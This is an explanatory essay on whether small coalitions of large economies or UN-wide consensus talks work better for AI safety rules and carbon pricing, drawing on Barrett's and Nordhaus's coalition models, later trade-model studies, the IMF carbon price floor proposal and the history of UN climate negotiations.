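# Small coalitions of major economies versus UN-wide negotiation on AI safety and carbon pricing

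## The argument for starting with a few large economies

Governments can set common rules on a cross-border problem in two ways. Some 190 states can negotiate together, usually under the United Nations, until nobody objects to the text. Or a small group, say ten large economies, can agree first and let others join later. The small group should finish sooner. Negotiations among all states may take years longer and produce weaker rules, but those rules would cover nearly every country.

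Governments are trying both small coalitions and UN-wide negotiation on carbon emissions and AI safety. The UN dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026 was the first AI forum for all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Two months later, 21 countries, not including the United States or China, called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). COP31, the 2026 UN climate talks, ended in November without consensus. By 4 December, Abramson (2026), the dean of Columbia University's climate school, was arguing in *Columbia Climate School Dean* that action cannot wait for unanimity.

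A carbon price is a charge per tonne of carbon dioxide, set by a government through a tax or by a market in tradable permits. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the AI rules discussed here apply mostly to the companies that build such models. Under a consensus rule, states adopt a decision only if no participating state formally objects, so a single government can block it. A government that dislikes a text can still let it pass by staying silent.

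Free riding means benefiting from other states' efforts without sharing the burden. Countries have an incentive to free ride on carbon cuts because each tonne one country avoids slows warming everywhere, while the people who pay for the cut are mostly in that country. AI safety creates a similar incentive. A country that makes its developers test their models before release bears the delay, while everyone else shares the reduction in risk.

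An issue-based coalition is a group of states that act together on one problem and choose members to suit it, regardless of region or alliance. A club is a coalition that makes joining worthwhile by giving members a benefit or imposing a penalty on outsiders. Ten states that each tax carbon are a coalition, and they become a club once they also charge for the carbon in outsiders' exports or penalize staying out in some other way.

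### Why fewer states might achieve more

The case for small groups starts from the veto. Suppose each government at a table is 99% likely to accept a given text, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them accept it is about 90% with ten governments and 15% with 190. Real governments bargain in blocs, trade favours and dislike being the last holdout, so this calculation probably exaggerates the gap, but unanimity is still harder to reach in a larger group. The economist Dennis Snower writes in *Learning to govern a fragmented world* (2026) that consensus increasingly leads to paralysis. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the president of Singapore and a defender of the UN system, said at Davos in January 2026 that consensus decision-making has kept several international organisations from moving forward in critical areas (*Transcript of President Tharman Shanmugaratnam’s remarks at the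 World Economic Forum Session*, published by his office in 2026).

States could keep the whole membership and drop the consensus rule, so difficulty reaching consensus is not enough reason to make the group small. Tharman suggests that the rule may need reform too. A small group that keeps the rule can have the same difficulty. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?*, an otherwise favorable account, acknowledges that the G20, with its 20 large members, sometimes struggles to reach consensus.

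Fewer parties should also need less time and effort to reach a deal. Ten governments make 45 pairs, each with its own possible quarrels and side deals, while 190 governments make 17,955. But the evidence that small groups save time is limited. The World Economic Forum cites I2U2, a partnership of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, whose leaders held a summit less than a year after the group formed, though holding a summit is not the same as reaching an agreement. One of Tharman's examples counts against the claim. The European Union and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, spent about 30 years on a trade deal with only two blocs at the table. By his account, the deal gained new urgency from the shock of April 2025, when the United States announced sweeping tariffs. If he is right, the shock sped up the deal when having only two parties had not. Chatham House's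 *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly suggests that rapid progress towards global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, but a crisis could speed up either small-coalition or UN-wide talks.

A better reason for starting small is that a few states account for most of the problem. In 2009 the world's 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Minilateralism*, an essay by the journalist Moisés Naím discussed below. Frontier AI is even more concentrated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the share of the world's AI computing capacity under American control at about 75%, and US companies' 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion, compared with nearly $100 billion in China.

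Twenty states together produce 75% of emissions, so a climate coalition can lose several members and still cover a good part of the problem. The United States alone holds 75% of computing capacity, so any AI coalition without it covers at most a quarter, and less if China also stays out. Such a coalition would need a source of influence other than its own share of the industry. Europe, for instance, has leverage as a major market for AI, as Tharman (2026) points out in *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder*, an interview from the same week in Davos.

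The argument therefore depends heavily on outsiders following, because a small agreement does nothing by itself about free riding. If ten states price carbon, the other 180 benefit from slower warming without contributing, and their factories may take business from factories inside the group. Advocates give several reasons why outsiders might follow anyway. One is that a few states can try out a rule and others can copy what works. Brookings' *Global economic governance* calls this "pathfinder multilateralism", and Tharman also calls small coalitions pathfinders. His evidence is an agreement on electronic commerce that 72 members of the World Trade Organization reached quite quickly, and which he thinks has a good chance of leading to a fuller consensus there. However, 72 members is not a small group, and the agreement had not yet led to that consensus in January 2026.

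A coalition might also influence outsiders through markets. Eco-Business' *The fossil-fuel endgame doesn’t require a COP consensus* raises the possibility that willing countries could use policy to push markets away from fossil fuels, so that outsiders would respond to prices without diplomats having to convince them. Snower's scheme for AI goes further and would penalize outsiders. Participating countries would agree on standards for frontier systems, then make access to their markets, financial systems, research networks and digital infrastructure depend on meeting them. This arrangement is a club in the strict sense, and economists have a formal theory of how large a club can grow before its members do better by leaving.

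### Naím's magic number and Carney's variable geometry

The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), but Naím popularized it with an essay in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in June 2009. He began by noting that the last successful global trade agreement dated from 1994, with 123 countries, and the last significant one on nuclear proliferation from 1995, with 185. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had 184 ratifications, but the United States was not among them, and many signatories had missed their targets. Naím advised giving up on getting nearly 200 countries to agree and instead convening "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact".

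Naím's "magic number" was the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on a problem, so it varied with the problem. For trade, it was the G20, whose members accounted for 85% of the world economy. It was about 20 for climate, 21 for nuclear proliferation and about a dozen for African poverty, including donors and the African countries most in need. Any other country could join later if it accepted the original group's rules. Naím expected excluded countries to call this approach undemocratic and exclusionary, but he argued that its flaws were minor compared with the stalemate in multilateral talks.

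The essay is more convincing about the problem than about the solution, because its examples of failure are all real negotiations, while its examples of small groups succeeding are all hypothetical. Six years later, nearly every country did agree to a large deal, the Paris climate agreement, and people still interpret it in opposite ways. Snower sees it as an example of the trouble with universal deals, since national commitments vary widely and enforcement is weak. Tharman agrees that enforcement is weak but says the agreement has still left the world in a much better place than in 2015.

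Ten is best taken as a round number for a group small enough to bargain and large enough to matter. Naím's figure for climate was 20 in 2009, and a piece on minilateralism carried by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) used "the 10 largest polluters" as its example. Tharman comes closest to the proposal for AI and climate together, but he gives no number. He speaks of a "solid core of countries" with enough of world trade, carbon emissions and technological expertise to found a new kind of multilateralism, "organised by domain". He had already called for a "coalition of the willing" on AI safety in May 2025, as Damazo-Santos (2025) reported in *AI can't be left to competitive forces alone, Singapore president says*. In the interview, Tharman adds that the more vulnerable countries are sometimes the first to want guardrails, and that the major powers eventually come on board. He also insists that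 small coalitions are a Plan B, which should strengthen the universal institutions and not replace them.

Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, made the most prominent recent case for the idea at Davos on 20 January 2026. He said that great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that the WTO, the UN and the COP climate talks are all under threat. In response, he proposed "variable geometry", which he defined as "different coalitions for different issues based on common values and interests" (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). His examples were the coalition supporting Ukraine, buyers' clubs for critical minerals built around the G7, and cooperation on AI among like-minded democracies.

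People often cite the speech in support of small coalitions on AI safety or carbon, but it only partly supports them. Carney proposed no carbon price. His stated aim on AI was that countries should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the superpowers and the giant cloud companies, so he was worried about dependence more than about dangerous models. He also allowed that some coalitions would include the vast majority of nations. In March he told Australia's parliament that variable geometry was the evolution of multilateralism, not a retreat from it, and that coalitions were needed "now to address immediate challenges". Gardels quotes that March speech at length in *Middle-Power Multilateralism In A Hard Power World*.

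Carney and Naím differ more deeply over which states to invite. Carney addressed middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers, and wanted partners with enough common ground to act together. Naím wanted the states needed to solve the problem, friendly or not. Snower's *Rebuilding the world order* makes the same distinction, calling the indispensable states "pivotal powers" and noting that a country may be pivotal on climate but not on digital technology. Snower would hold such a coalition together with peer review, conditional access to benefits and graduated sanctions, whereas Carney relies more on trust and legitimacy. The two groups of states might overlap a good deal on carbon, but they differ on frontier AI because both superpowers are pivotal and neither is a middle power.

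### The case against, and the replies to Carney

A small agreement creates no duty for states outside it. International lawyers noticed this early. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) complained that Naím and his first respondents had almost entirely ignored questions of legality and norms. Naím would let other states join later, but this does not fully answer the complaint, since they would have to accept rules that others wrote. The political analyst Ian Bremmer warns in a column on interest.co.nz that a strategy which treats non-Western powers as rule-takers will produce "empty alliances and weak institutions".

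The governments that volunteer may be those that give up little by joining, because their power stations already run on wind or they have no frontier AI company to restrain. A coalition of such governments can form quickly and agree on strict-sounding terms because those terms change almost nothing that its members do.

The largest actors may also stay away. The think tank Bruegel has proposed that advanced and developing countries link tiered carbon prices with a common charge on the carbon in imports, in a plan that leaves out the United States for now. The actions of big emitters and the outcome of the universal talks can also affect the coalition. Singapore, whose president argues for the solid core, has a carbon tax, and Tan (2026) reports in *In the COP summit ‘dragon boat race’, all must row* that the failure to agree at COP31 could affect the rate it sets for 2028 to 2030.

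Carney's critics mostly accepted his method but doubted that the conditions for it existed. *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026), a reply from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, published in Internationale Politik, backs flexible coalitions of willing and able states. But it warns that Washington and Beijing can play middle powers off against one another, and notes that Carney had just been in Beijing agreeing a strategic partnership with a government whose coercion his speech hardly mentioned. It argues that a serious alliance of middle powers would stand by any member under pressure, which they did not do when China put pressure on Japan over remarks about Taiwan. It also urges middle powers not to neglect formal organisations while they pursue informal ones. Its example of the treaty banning landmines, which Canada led like-minded states to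 create in the 1990s, bears on how long coalitions last, since five European countries facing Russia have now announced that they are leaving it.

*Carney's Remarkable Message to Middle Powers* (Besch, Feldstein and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is more favourable. In it, Stewart Patrick supports small coalitions on trade, climate and technology, but thinks that solidarity between richer and poorer middle powers will be "the work of years, not months". That is a problem for a proposal whose main attraction is speed. Alicia Wanless sees a risk of short-termism. Steve Feldstein, writing about American pressure on allies, argues that economic coercion works better on partners, who have a relationship to lose, than on rivals, who expect little from one. The same applies to clubs, so a club's penalties might move friendly countries that lag behind but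 not hostile ones.

AI adds a further complication. Daley observes in *Carney’s Variable Geometry Needs Constraints in the AI Age* that AI depends on electricity, chips, networks and models, and that the right partners for securing chips are not the right partners for model safety. This would naturally lead to several overlapping coalitions. Daley fears they will drift, lose public legitimacy and end up with standards shaped by whoever owns the computing power.

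### Four questions for the cases

There is a fair amount of evidence on this question, because governments have tried small coalitions, large treaties and mixtures of the two on climate, the ozone layer, money laundering, corporate tax and now AI. The cases can be compared by who joined, what they agreed and how fast, what pressure outsiders faced, and whether the laggards acted.

How much of the problem a coalition's members account for matters more than how many members it has. It also helps to know whether they had to change anything to join. Governments can agree on a declaration in a weekend, so speed should be measured by how long they take to accept definite obligations to each other. A quick promise to cooperate should not rank above a slower promise to cut emissions. A coalition can put material pressure on outsiders, such as a charge on their exports or the loss of a market, or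 peer pressure through comparison, criticism and reputation.

The hardest question to answer is whether first movers cause laggards to act. A first mover is a state that adopts a policy before most others, and a laggard is one that has not adopted it although others have. When a laggard acts, the coalition will be tempted to take the credit, but the laggard may have acted because it needed the revenue, its government had changed or the technology had become cheap. Adoption dates and membership lists cannot show which reason applied, so researchers need evidence of what the state would have done without the coalition.

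## Climate clubs and the theory of coalition size

In a standard model of environmental treaties, a coalition of ten countries shrinks to three unless members lose something by leaving. Economists who model these treaties are less hopeful about cooperation among ten governments than supporters of small coalitions, who tend to assume that ten is few enough.

Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. An injured government can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept a punishment. A treaty therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving. Economists call a coalition stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

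### Why only three of ten countries stay

A chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through an example that Barrett first used in a 1992 paper. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit that any country cuts is worth b to each of the ten, so total cuts of Q are worth bQ to each country. A country that cuts q units pays cq²/2, so each further unit costs it more than the last.

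A country acting alone ignores the benefit to the other nine, so it cuts emissions until the next unit costs it as much as it gains, at q = b/c. In units of b/c, each country cuts 1, for a total of 10. If all ten cooperated, they would count the benefit to everyone and each would cut 10, for a total of 100.

Now suppose k countries form a coalition and choose their cuts to maximize their combined payoff. Each member counts the benefit to all k members, so it cuts k units. Together the members cut k² units, while the 10 − k outsiders still cut one unit each, so total abatement is k² + 10 − k. In units of b²/c, each member's payoff is this total minus k²/2, and each outsider's is the total minus 1/2.

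A country that leaves a coalition of k members saves most of its costs, but the remaining members also cut emissions less because they weigh the benefits to one fewer country. The departing country's net gain is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, which is negative for a coalition of two, zero for three and positive for anything larger.

| Members | Total abatement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Gain to a member from leaving |
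|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 31.5 |

If one country quits a coalition of all ten, the other nine cut nine units each instead of ten, the quitter cuts only one, and total abatement falls from 100 to 82. The quitter loses 18 in benefits, but its costs fall from 50 to 0.5, so it comes out 31.5 ahead. Every member has the same incentive to leave, so the coalition shrinks until three are left. The third is indifferent between joining and staying out, and Barrett assumes that an indifferent country joins.

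A coalition of three raises total abatement from 10 to 16, compared with 100 under full cooperation. It achieves about 12% of the possible welfare gain, and each of the seven free riders gains more than each member. To keep all ten in the coalition, something outside the model would have to reduce a leaver's payoff by at least 31.5, nearly two-thirds of a member's payoff under full cooperation.

This is a problem for the proposal that ten large economies should go first. The ten countries in the example can represent those economies, and a group of that size is already too large for its own climate benefits alone to hold it together. Adding countries does not help, because with 190 identical countries the stable coalition would still have three members. It would raise total abatement from 190 to 196, while full cooperation would raise it to 36,100.

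### Repeated meetings and other cost curves

Governments deal with each other year after year, so a country that cheats today might suffer for it later. Suppose all ten agree that if anyone cheats, they will all stop cooperating for good. A country that cheats gains 40.5 in the first year, while the others are still making their full cuts, and then loses 40.5 every year after that. It will keep making its cuts as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. The same condition holds for any number of countries, so on this account even a treaty among 190 could last.

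But carrying out the threat would also hurt the countries doing the punishing, as the FAO chapter explains. If they punished a cheat, the other nine countries would also drop from 50 to 9.5 a year, so they would be better off forgiving it and starting again. Every country can foresee this, so the threat deters nobody. A second model in Barrett's 1994 article allows only punishments that the punishers would not want to renegotiate. It too implies that agreements can do little when many countries are involved. In one set of calculations in the FAO chapter, the number of countries that could sustain full cooperation fell from 102 to 67 as the gains from cooperating roughly doubled.

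The number three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Other formulas in the FAO chapter give stable coalitions of anything from no countries to all of them. Across these formulas, large coalitions are stable when members would have done nearly as much without a treaty, and only small ones are stable when there is a lot to gain from cooperating. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) found that three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 are a small number for others. There is therefore no general reason to expect ten to be the right size for both carbon and AI.

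This pattern gives some theoretical support to the suspicion that governments most readily join agreements that require little of them. It also means that nearly universal membership is, on its own, weak evidence of an agreement's success.

### Nordhaus's tariff on outsiders

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, accepted Barrett's diagnosis and looked for an external penalty large enough to make joining a coalition in a country's interest. He called the underlying problem the "small coalition paradox". In his version of the ten-country case, he allowed several coalitions to form, and the result was five pairs. In Barrett's terms, five pairs would cut 20 units, slightly more than one group of three but only a fifth of what full cooperation would achieve.

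Members of Nordhaus's club must keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, using either a tax or a permit market. They must also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the carbon content. Most earlier proposals would have taxed only the carbon in imports. Nordhaus thought this too weak, because most emissions don't come from producing traded goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a charge on traded carbon would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

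Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions. Nine are single economies, such as the United States, the EU, China and India, and the rest are groups of countries. Each region joins only if doing so raises its national income, after counting climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effect of tariffs. A coalition is stable only if no group of regions, of any size, could do better by switching sides together. Nordhaus ran the model for all 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%. In each run, he set the target price equal to the assumed worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

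| Target price per tonne | What the tariff achieved | Emissions cut if every region joins |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | Every region joins at 2% or more | 9% |
| $25 | Every region joins at 2% or more; six stay out at 1% | 18% |
| $50 | Over 90% of the possible gains at 5%; two regions stay out at 6% | 36% |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at 10% | 72% |

Without a tariff, no country joined at any carbon price. This result is even bleaker than Barrett's coalition of three because Nordhaus fixes the price in advance, whereas Barrett's coalition chooses its own level of effort and can settle for a modest one. Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that took on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, with no penalties, and that coalition collapsed in every simulation.

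His example of the US decision whether to join shows how the tariff works. It assumes a target carbon price of $25 and that all other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, joining would raise US spending on abatement from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion a year but increase the climate damage it avoids only from $7.3 billion to $10.7 billion, leaving it $8.2 billion worse off. With a 4% tariff, the United States would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining, because it would collect the tariff from countries still outside. Even after the $8.2 billion loss, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

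Most of that swing comes from taxing other outsiders, and this income disappears once everyone has joined. The last country's only trade incentive to join is avoiding the tariff. Nordhaus estimated that being the sole outsider would cost the United States $10 billion a year at a 2% tariff, only a little more than the $8.2 billion it loses on climate policy by joining. The low tariffs in the table are therefore barely enough to make joining worthwhile, and a government that considered a carbon tax politically damaging might well refuse.

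The $100 case fails because the tariff does not rise with the club's carbon price. A country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage would choose a carbon price of $2.50 on its own when the worldwide damage is $25 a tonne, and $10 when it is $100. Joining the club would raise its price from $2.50 to $25 in the first case and from $10 to $100 in the second. The second increase costs the country far more, but the trade penalty for refusing is the same. At medium tariff rates, the $100 club attracted so few members that the global average carbon price was lower than under the $50 club.

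Nordhaus's central estimate of the damage per tonne was about $24, so a club that works at carbon prices up to $50 looked ample. Ten years later, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, used $156, derived from US Environmental Protection Agency estimates. If the higher figure is right, Nordhaus's small tariffs would support a carbon price well below the damage per tonne.

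### Who starts the club

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour published their study in *Econometrica* in September 2025. They modelled trade among 13 countries, the EU and five groups of neighbouring countries, in 17 industries plus energy, using 2014 data. Their model follows fossil fuels from extraction to use, so when one country burns less oil, the world price falls and others burn more. Countries in the model also differ in how much they care about climate damage, which the economists inferred from each government's environmental taxes.

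"Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?" compares two uses of trade policy. In one, each government sets the carbon tax and border taxes that suit it best, without trying to recruit others. The border taxes then cut world emissions by a further 1.3%, only 3.4% of the extra reduction that a worldwide carbon price at the right level would bring. Taxes on imported carbon miss goods that are not traded, and they lower world energy prices, which encourages other countries to use more energy. In the model, they also give foreign firms no reason to become cleaner, because they are based on the national average for each industry instead of each firm's own emissions. This last objection may not apply to the EU's actual levy, which tries to measure emissions firm by firm.

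In the other use, a group of countries founds a club. Members adopt the target carbon price, trade freely with each other and charge outsiders whatever import and export taxes benefit members most. Outsiders retaliate with the taxes that benefit them most. The economists looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would choose to join.

| Founders | Highest carbon price that all countries accept | Cut in world CO2 emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
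|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

All three clubs eventually include every country, but the carbon price depends on the founders. Founders with a larger combined market can threaten outsiders with larger losses, so outsiders will accept a higher price to avoid them. In the club that the EU and the United States start, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey join in the first round because they trade heavily with the founders. Their joining increases the losses that the next countries would face by staying out. China joins towards the end, and Australia and India join last. Big developing countries such as India and Indonesia are close to indifferent between joining and staying out, and their reluctance is largely what limits the price.

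The best support from economic modelling for starting small is the finding that a climate club with the right three founders would get the world two-thirds of the way to the ideal cut in emissions.

The penalties, though, are much harsher than Nordhaus's. The trade taxes that best serve a member amount to about 17% on a typical product even before any charge for carbon. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also assume that the founders are committed to the club. They checked that founders end up better off than they are today, which is a weaker test than Barrett's requirement that no member could do better still by leaving. In following the club's growth, they also assume that leaving damages a country's reputation, and more so as the club gets bigger, but they confirmed that no single non-founder would gain by leaving the final club even without this assumption.

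None of the three founding groups closely matches the politics of 2026. Bruegel proposes a coalition without the United States that would include the EU, China and as many other countries as possible. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour did not report results for the EU and China without the United States. The United States, with about a fifth of world output, would be free to retaliate against such a club and to trade with other non-members.

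### The IMF staff's price floor for six emitters

Before the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, the IMF economists Parry, Black and Roaf (2021) proposed a gentler arrangement. In *Proposal for an International Carbon Price Floor Among Large Emitters*, they suggested that a few large emitters agree on a minimum carbon price. The six members in their main example were China, the United States, India, the EU, Canada and the United Kingdom, and others could join later. By 2030 the floor would be $75 a tonne for advanced economies, $50 for richer emerging economies such as China and $25 for poorer ones such as India.

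The price floor is meant partly to simplify the bargaining. Under the Paris Agreement, each of 195 parties sets its own target, and these targets use different base years and measures. Shares of a global emissions limit are even harder to negotiate, since a larger share for one country leaves less for the others. With a price floor, governments would negotiate a single number, or three with the tiers. The floor would initially cover only power stations and industry, where emissions are easiest to monitor, and a government that could not get a carbon tax past its voters could use regulations with the same effect on emissions.

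If the six economies only met the Paris pledges they had made by June 2021, emissions in 2030 would be 10.9% below the level expected without new policies. If they also adopted the tiered floor, the cut would be 22.6%. Parry and colleagues present these as global figures, although a heading in their table refers to G20 emissions. They estimate that limiting warming to 2°C requires a cut of at least 20.8%, so action by the six would be just enough for that goal but far short of the 46.6% needed for 1.5°C. Extending the tiered floor to the whole G20 would raise the cut only to 24.6%.

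That last comparison is a good argument for a small group. Going from six negotiating parties to the whole G20 adds only two percentage points, because China, the United States, India and the EU already account for over 60% of projected emissions. But nearly all the extra abatement within the six would have to come from China and India. The economists estimate that even a $75 floor would require no more of the United States, Canada, Britain or the largest EU countries than their Paris pledges already did. The calculation also relies on the rich members keeping those pledges, and Bruegel notes that the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2025.

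The plan contains no serious penalty for staying out or leaving. Parry and colleagues at the IMF considered a border charge as a penalty but doubted that it would do much, since the carbon in exports from heavy industry is typically only 2% to 10% of a country's emissions. They relied instead on reciprocity, because a country that would not adopt a carbon price alone may be far better off if all the large emitters adopt one together. But this is also true in Barrett's example, where every country prefers full cooperation to none and the coalition of ten still collapses. Members of a small group might cheat less if each can see what the others are charging, but Parry and colleagues did not model this.

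A better reply from Parry and colleagues is that most countries would gain from a carbon price even if no other country had one, because burning less coal also cleans the air at home. They estimated that a $50 price would cost India's economy about $15 billion in 2030 and expected the health benefits to be much larger. Adding such a local benefit to Barrett's example would lead every country to cut emissions more on its own, but the stable coalition would still have three members, because the benefit does not depend on what other countries do. A price floor low enough to be in each member's own interest could survive without penalties. It would then help governments overcome opposition at home, and free riding would not be the main obstacle.

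Money is another possible inducement. The IMF economists suggested a fund of perhaps $10 billion a year for poorer members, about 1% of what a $50 carbon price would raise across the G20. Bruegel adopts their tiers, in euros, and adds technology transfer and help replacing coal power. It estimates that paying for developing countries to clean up their power sectors would cost the advanced economies and China together less than 0.2% of their GDP a year, or about 0.3% for a group of funders that included neither China nor the United States. Nordhaus was wary of side payments because members can always overturn one division of the gains by proposing another that a majority prefers. He would have exempted the poorest countries from the club's obligations instead.

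### When countries differ

In Barrett's example, countries are identical and each would rather let others form the coalition, so it is unclear who would start one. Real countries differ, and if some gain more from a treaty than others, they are the natural founders. But according to the FAO chapter, unequal countries can settle into more than one stable arrangement, so the model no longer gives a single prediction.

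Differences between regions also give members reason to disagree about the target price. Nordhaus calculated which price would suit each region best if the worldwide damage were $25 a tonne. It was $9 for South Africa, $14 for China, $28 for the United States and $38 for the EU. South Africa, with its carbon-intensive economy, joined in only 45% of the runs that had a tariff, while Canada joined in 88%. A club of the willing would presumably start with the countries that want a high price, and they may then have to lower it to attract the most important emitters. Every region preferred a weak club to no agreement, so there is room for a bargain.

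Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, find that the countries that gain most from trade agreements also produce more trade-related emissions, so the threat of losing market access falls on roughly the countries a climate club would want to influence. But they also find that one country's carbon tax raises prices for consumers elsewhere, so people whose governments never agreed to the tax bear part of the burden.

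### Retaliation, credibility and trade law

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate because the treaty creating the club would forbid it. This is hard to accept, since countries that refuse to join are not bound by the club's rules. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour dropped the assumption, and their clubs still attracted every country. However, their model allows only limited retaliation. Outsiders tax their trade with members in the way that best serves their own economies, but they keep their existing tariffs on one another and do not form a rival bloc, cut off a critical mineral, or make threats over security. The model probably understates the risk of starting a club when members depend on an outsider for something they cannot easily replace.

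Members must also be willing to impose the penalty. Many sanctions hurt the countries that impose them too, which is why a threat to abandon a whole treaty because one member cheats is so hard to believe. Nordhaus argues that a modest tariff is different, and in his model members want to impose it. A large economy that taxes imports pushes down the price foreign sellers receive, so it can gain from the tariff while the outsider loses.

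If tariffs on outsiders are profitable, members also have a reason to keep some countries out, or to find fault with the carbon policies of those that apply, and he does not resolve this problem. Outsiders may also doubt that joining will protect them. Both models start from the fairly low tariffs of 2011 and 2014, and the threat of a 2% tariff matters less to an exporter that already faces much higher tariffs for unrelated reasons. A firm promise of free trade inside the club would then be worth more, but only if outsiders believed it.

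Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate. He recommended splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, for instance on individual gases, so that each could be enforced in a way that suited it. Some environmental policies do use trade penalties. The ozone treaty included trade bans, and the EU now charges for the carbon in some imports. Both measures target goods connected with the environmental harm, whereas Nordhaus's tariff would apply to shoes and furniture as well as steel.

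For that reason his tariff would probably break current trade law, as Nordhaus acknowledged. He thought it unwise to fit the tariff into existing exceptions, and proposed "climate amendments" to trade law that would allow it and prohibit retaliation. He also warned that the danger to the trading system was serious, and that governments should accept it only for clear climate benefits. He described the club as an extended example, not a specific proposal.

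The amendments would need support from countries outside the club, which is the difficulty small coalitions are supposed to avoid. Under the WTO's founding agreement, changes to the rules on equal treatment of trading partners and on tariff commitments take effect only when every member accepts them. Even a temporary waiver needs the votes of three-quarters of them. The countries facing the tariff would therefore have a say in whether it was lawful, and a club of ten could not outvote them.

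Club members could ignore the rules, as governments sometimes do, but they would be asking outsiders to respect one agreement while breaking another. They could instead charge for the carbon in imports, which is more likely to survive a legal challenge because it treats goods according to their emissions. Nordhaus, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, and the IMF economists all expected such a charge to have little effect by itself. Bruegel is more hopeful, if several large markets adopt the same charge and combine it with finance for poorer members.

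## UN climate talks and the vote on a carbon price for shipping

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty behind the annual COP talks, has 198 parties and no agreed rule for voting. In 1991, while governments were negotiating the treaty, the draft rules of procedure let a two-thirds majority decide once attempts at consensus had failed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected, on the advice of American climate-denial groups, according to an article carried by The Energy Mix in November 2025. Adopting the rules required consensus, so the objection blocked them. Each conference now applies the draft rules without rule 42, which covers voting. COP30 in Belém, Brazil, did so in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025*.

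A few oil producers thereby gave every country a veto, though a determined chair can sometimes override it. At Cancún in 2010, the conference president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, declared a package adopted over Bolivia's protest, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. Two years later in Doha, the chair overrode Russia's objections in the same way. The following June, Russia and two allies held up one of the main negotiating bodies for a whole two-week session, so overriding a large state is much riskier.

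The parties can also legally introduce voting by amending the convention, which takes a three-quarters vote. Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed such an amendment in 2011. But an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so the governments most attached to their veto could refuse. The proposal never gathered enough support, and COP31 put it on hold again on its opening day, 9 November 2026, as Goodfellow (2026) notes in *The COP we need*, a blog that campaigns for voting reform.

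Most UN environmental treaties allow votes, but governments rarely hold them. The parties to the ozone treaty did not vote until 2016. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer quoted by The Energy Mix, argues that consensus works under these treaties only because the possibility of a vote gives reluctant governments a reason to bargain. In the climate talks, which lack voting rules, those governments can simply wait. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher, favours voting rules but doubts that their absence is the main reason for slow progress.

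### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Parties, November 2025 | Who had to limit emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC | 1992 | March 1994 | 198 | No country by a fixed amount |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 192 | Industrialised and former communist countries, by binding targets |
| Copenhagen Accord | Never (December 2009) | – | – | Countries that volunteered a pledge |
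| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 195 | Every party, by a target it sets itself |

The Kyoto Protocol had 192 parties, but only about three dozen of them had emissions targets. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. President Clinton signed Kyoto but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol could take effect only once it covered 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for more than a third of those emissions, so without it the protocol needed Russia, which ratified in late 2004.

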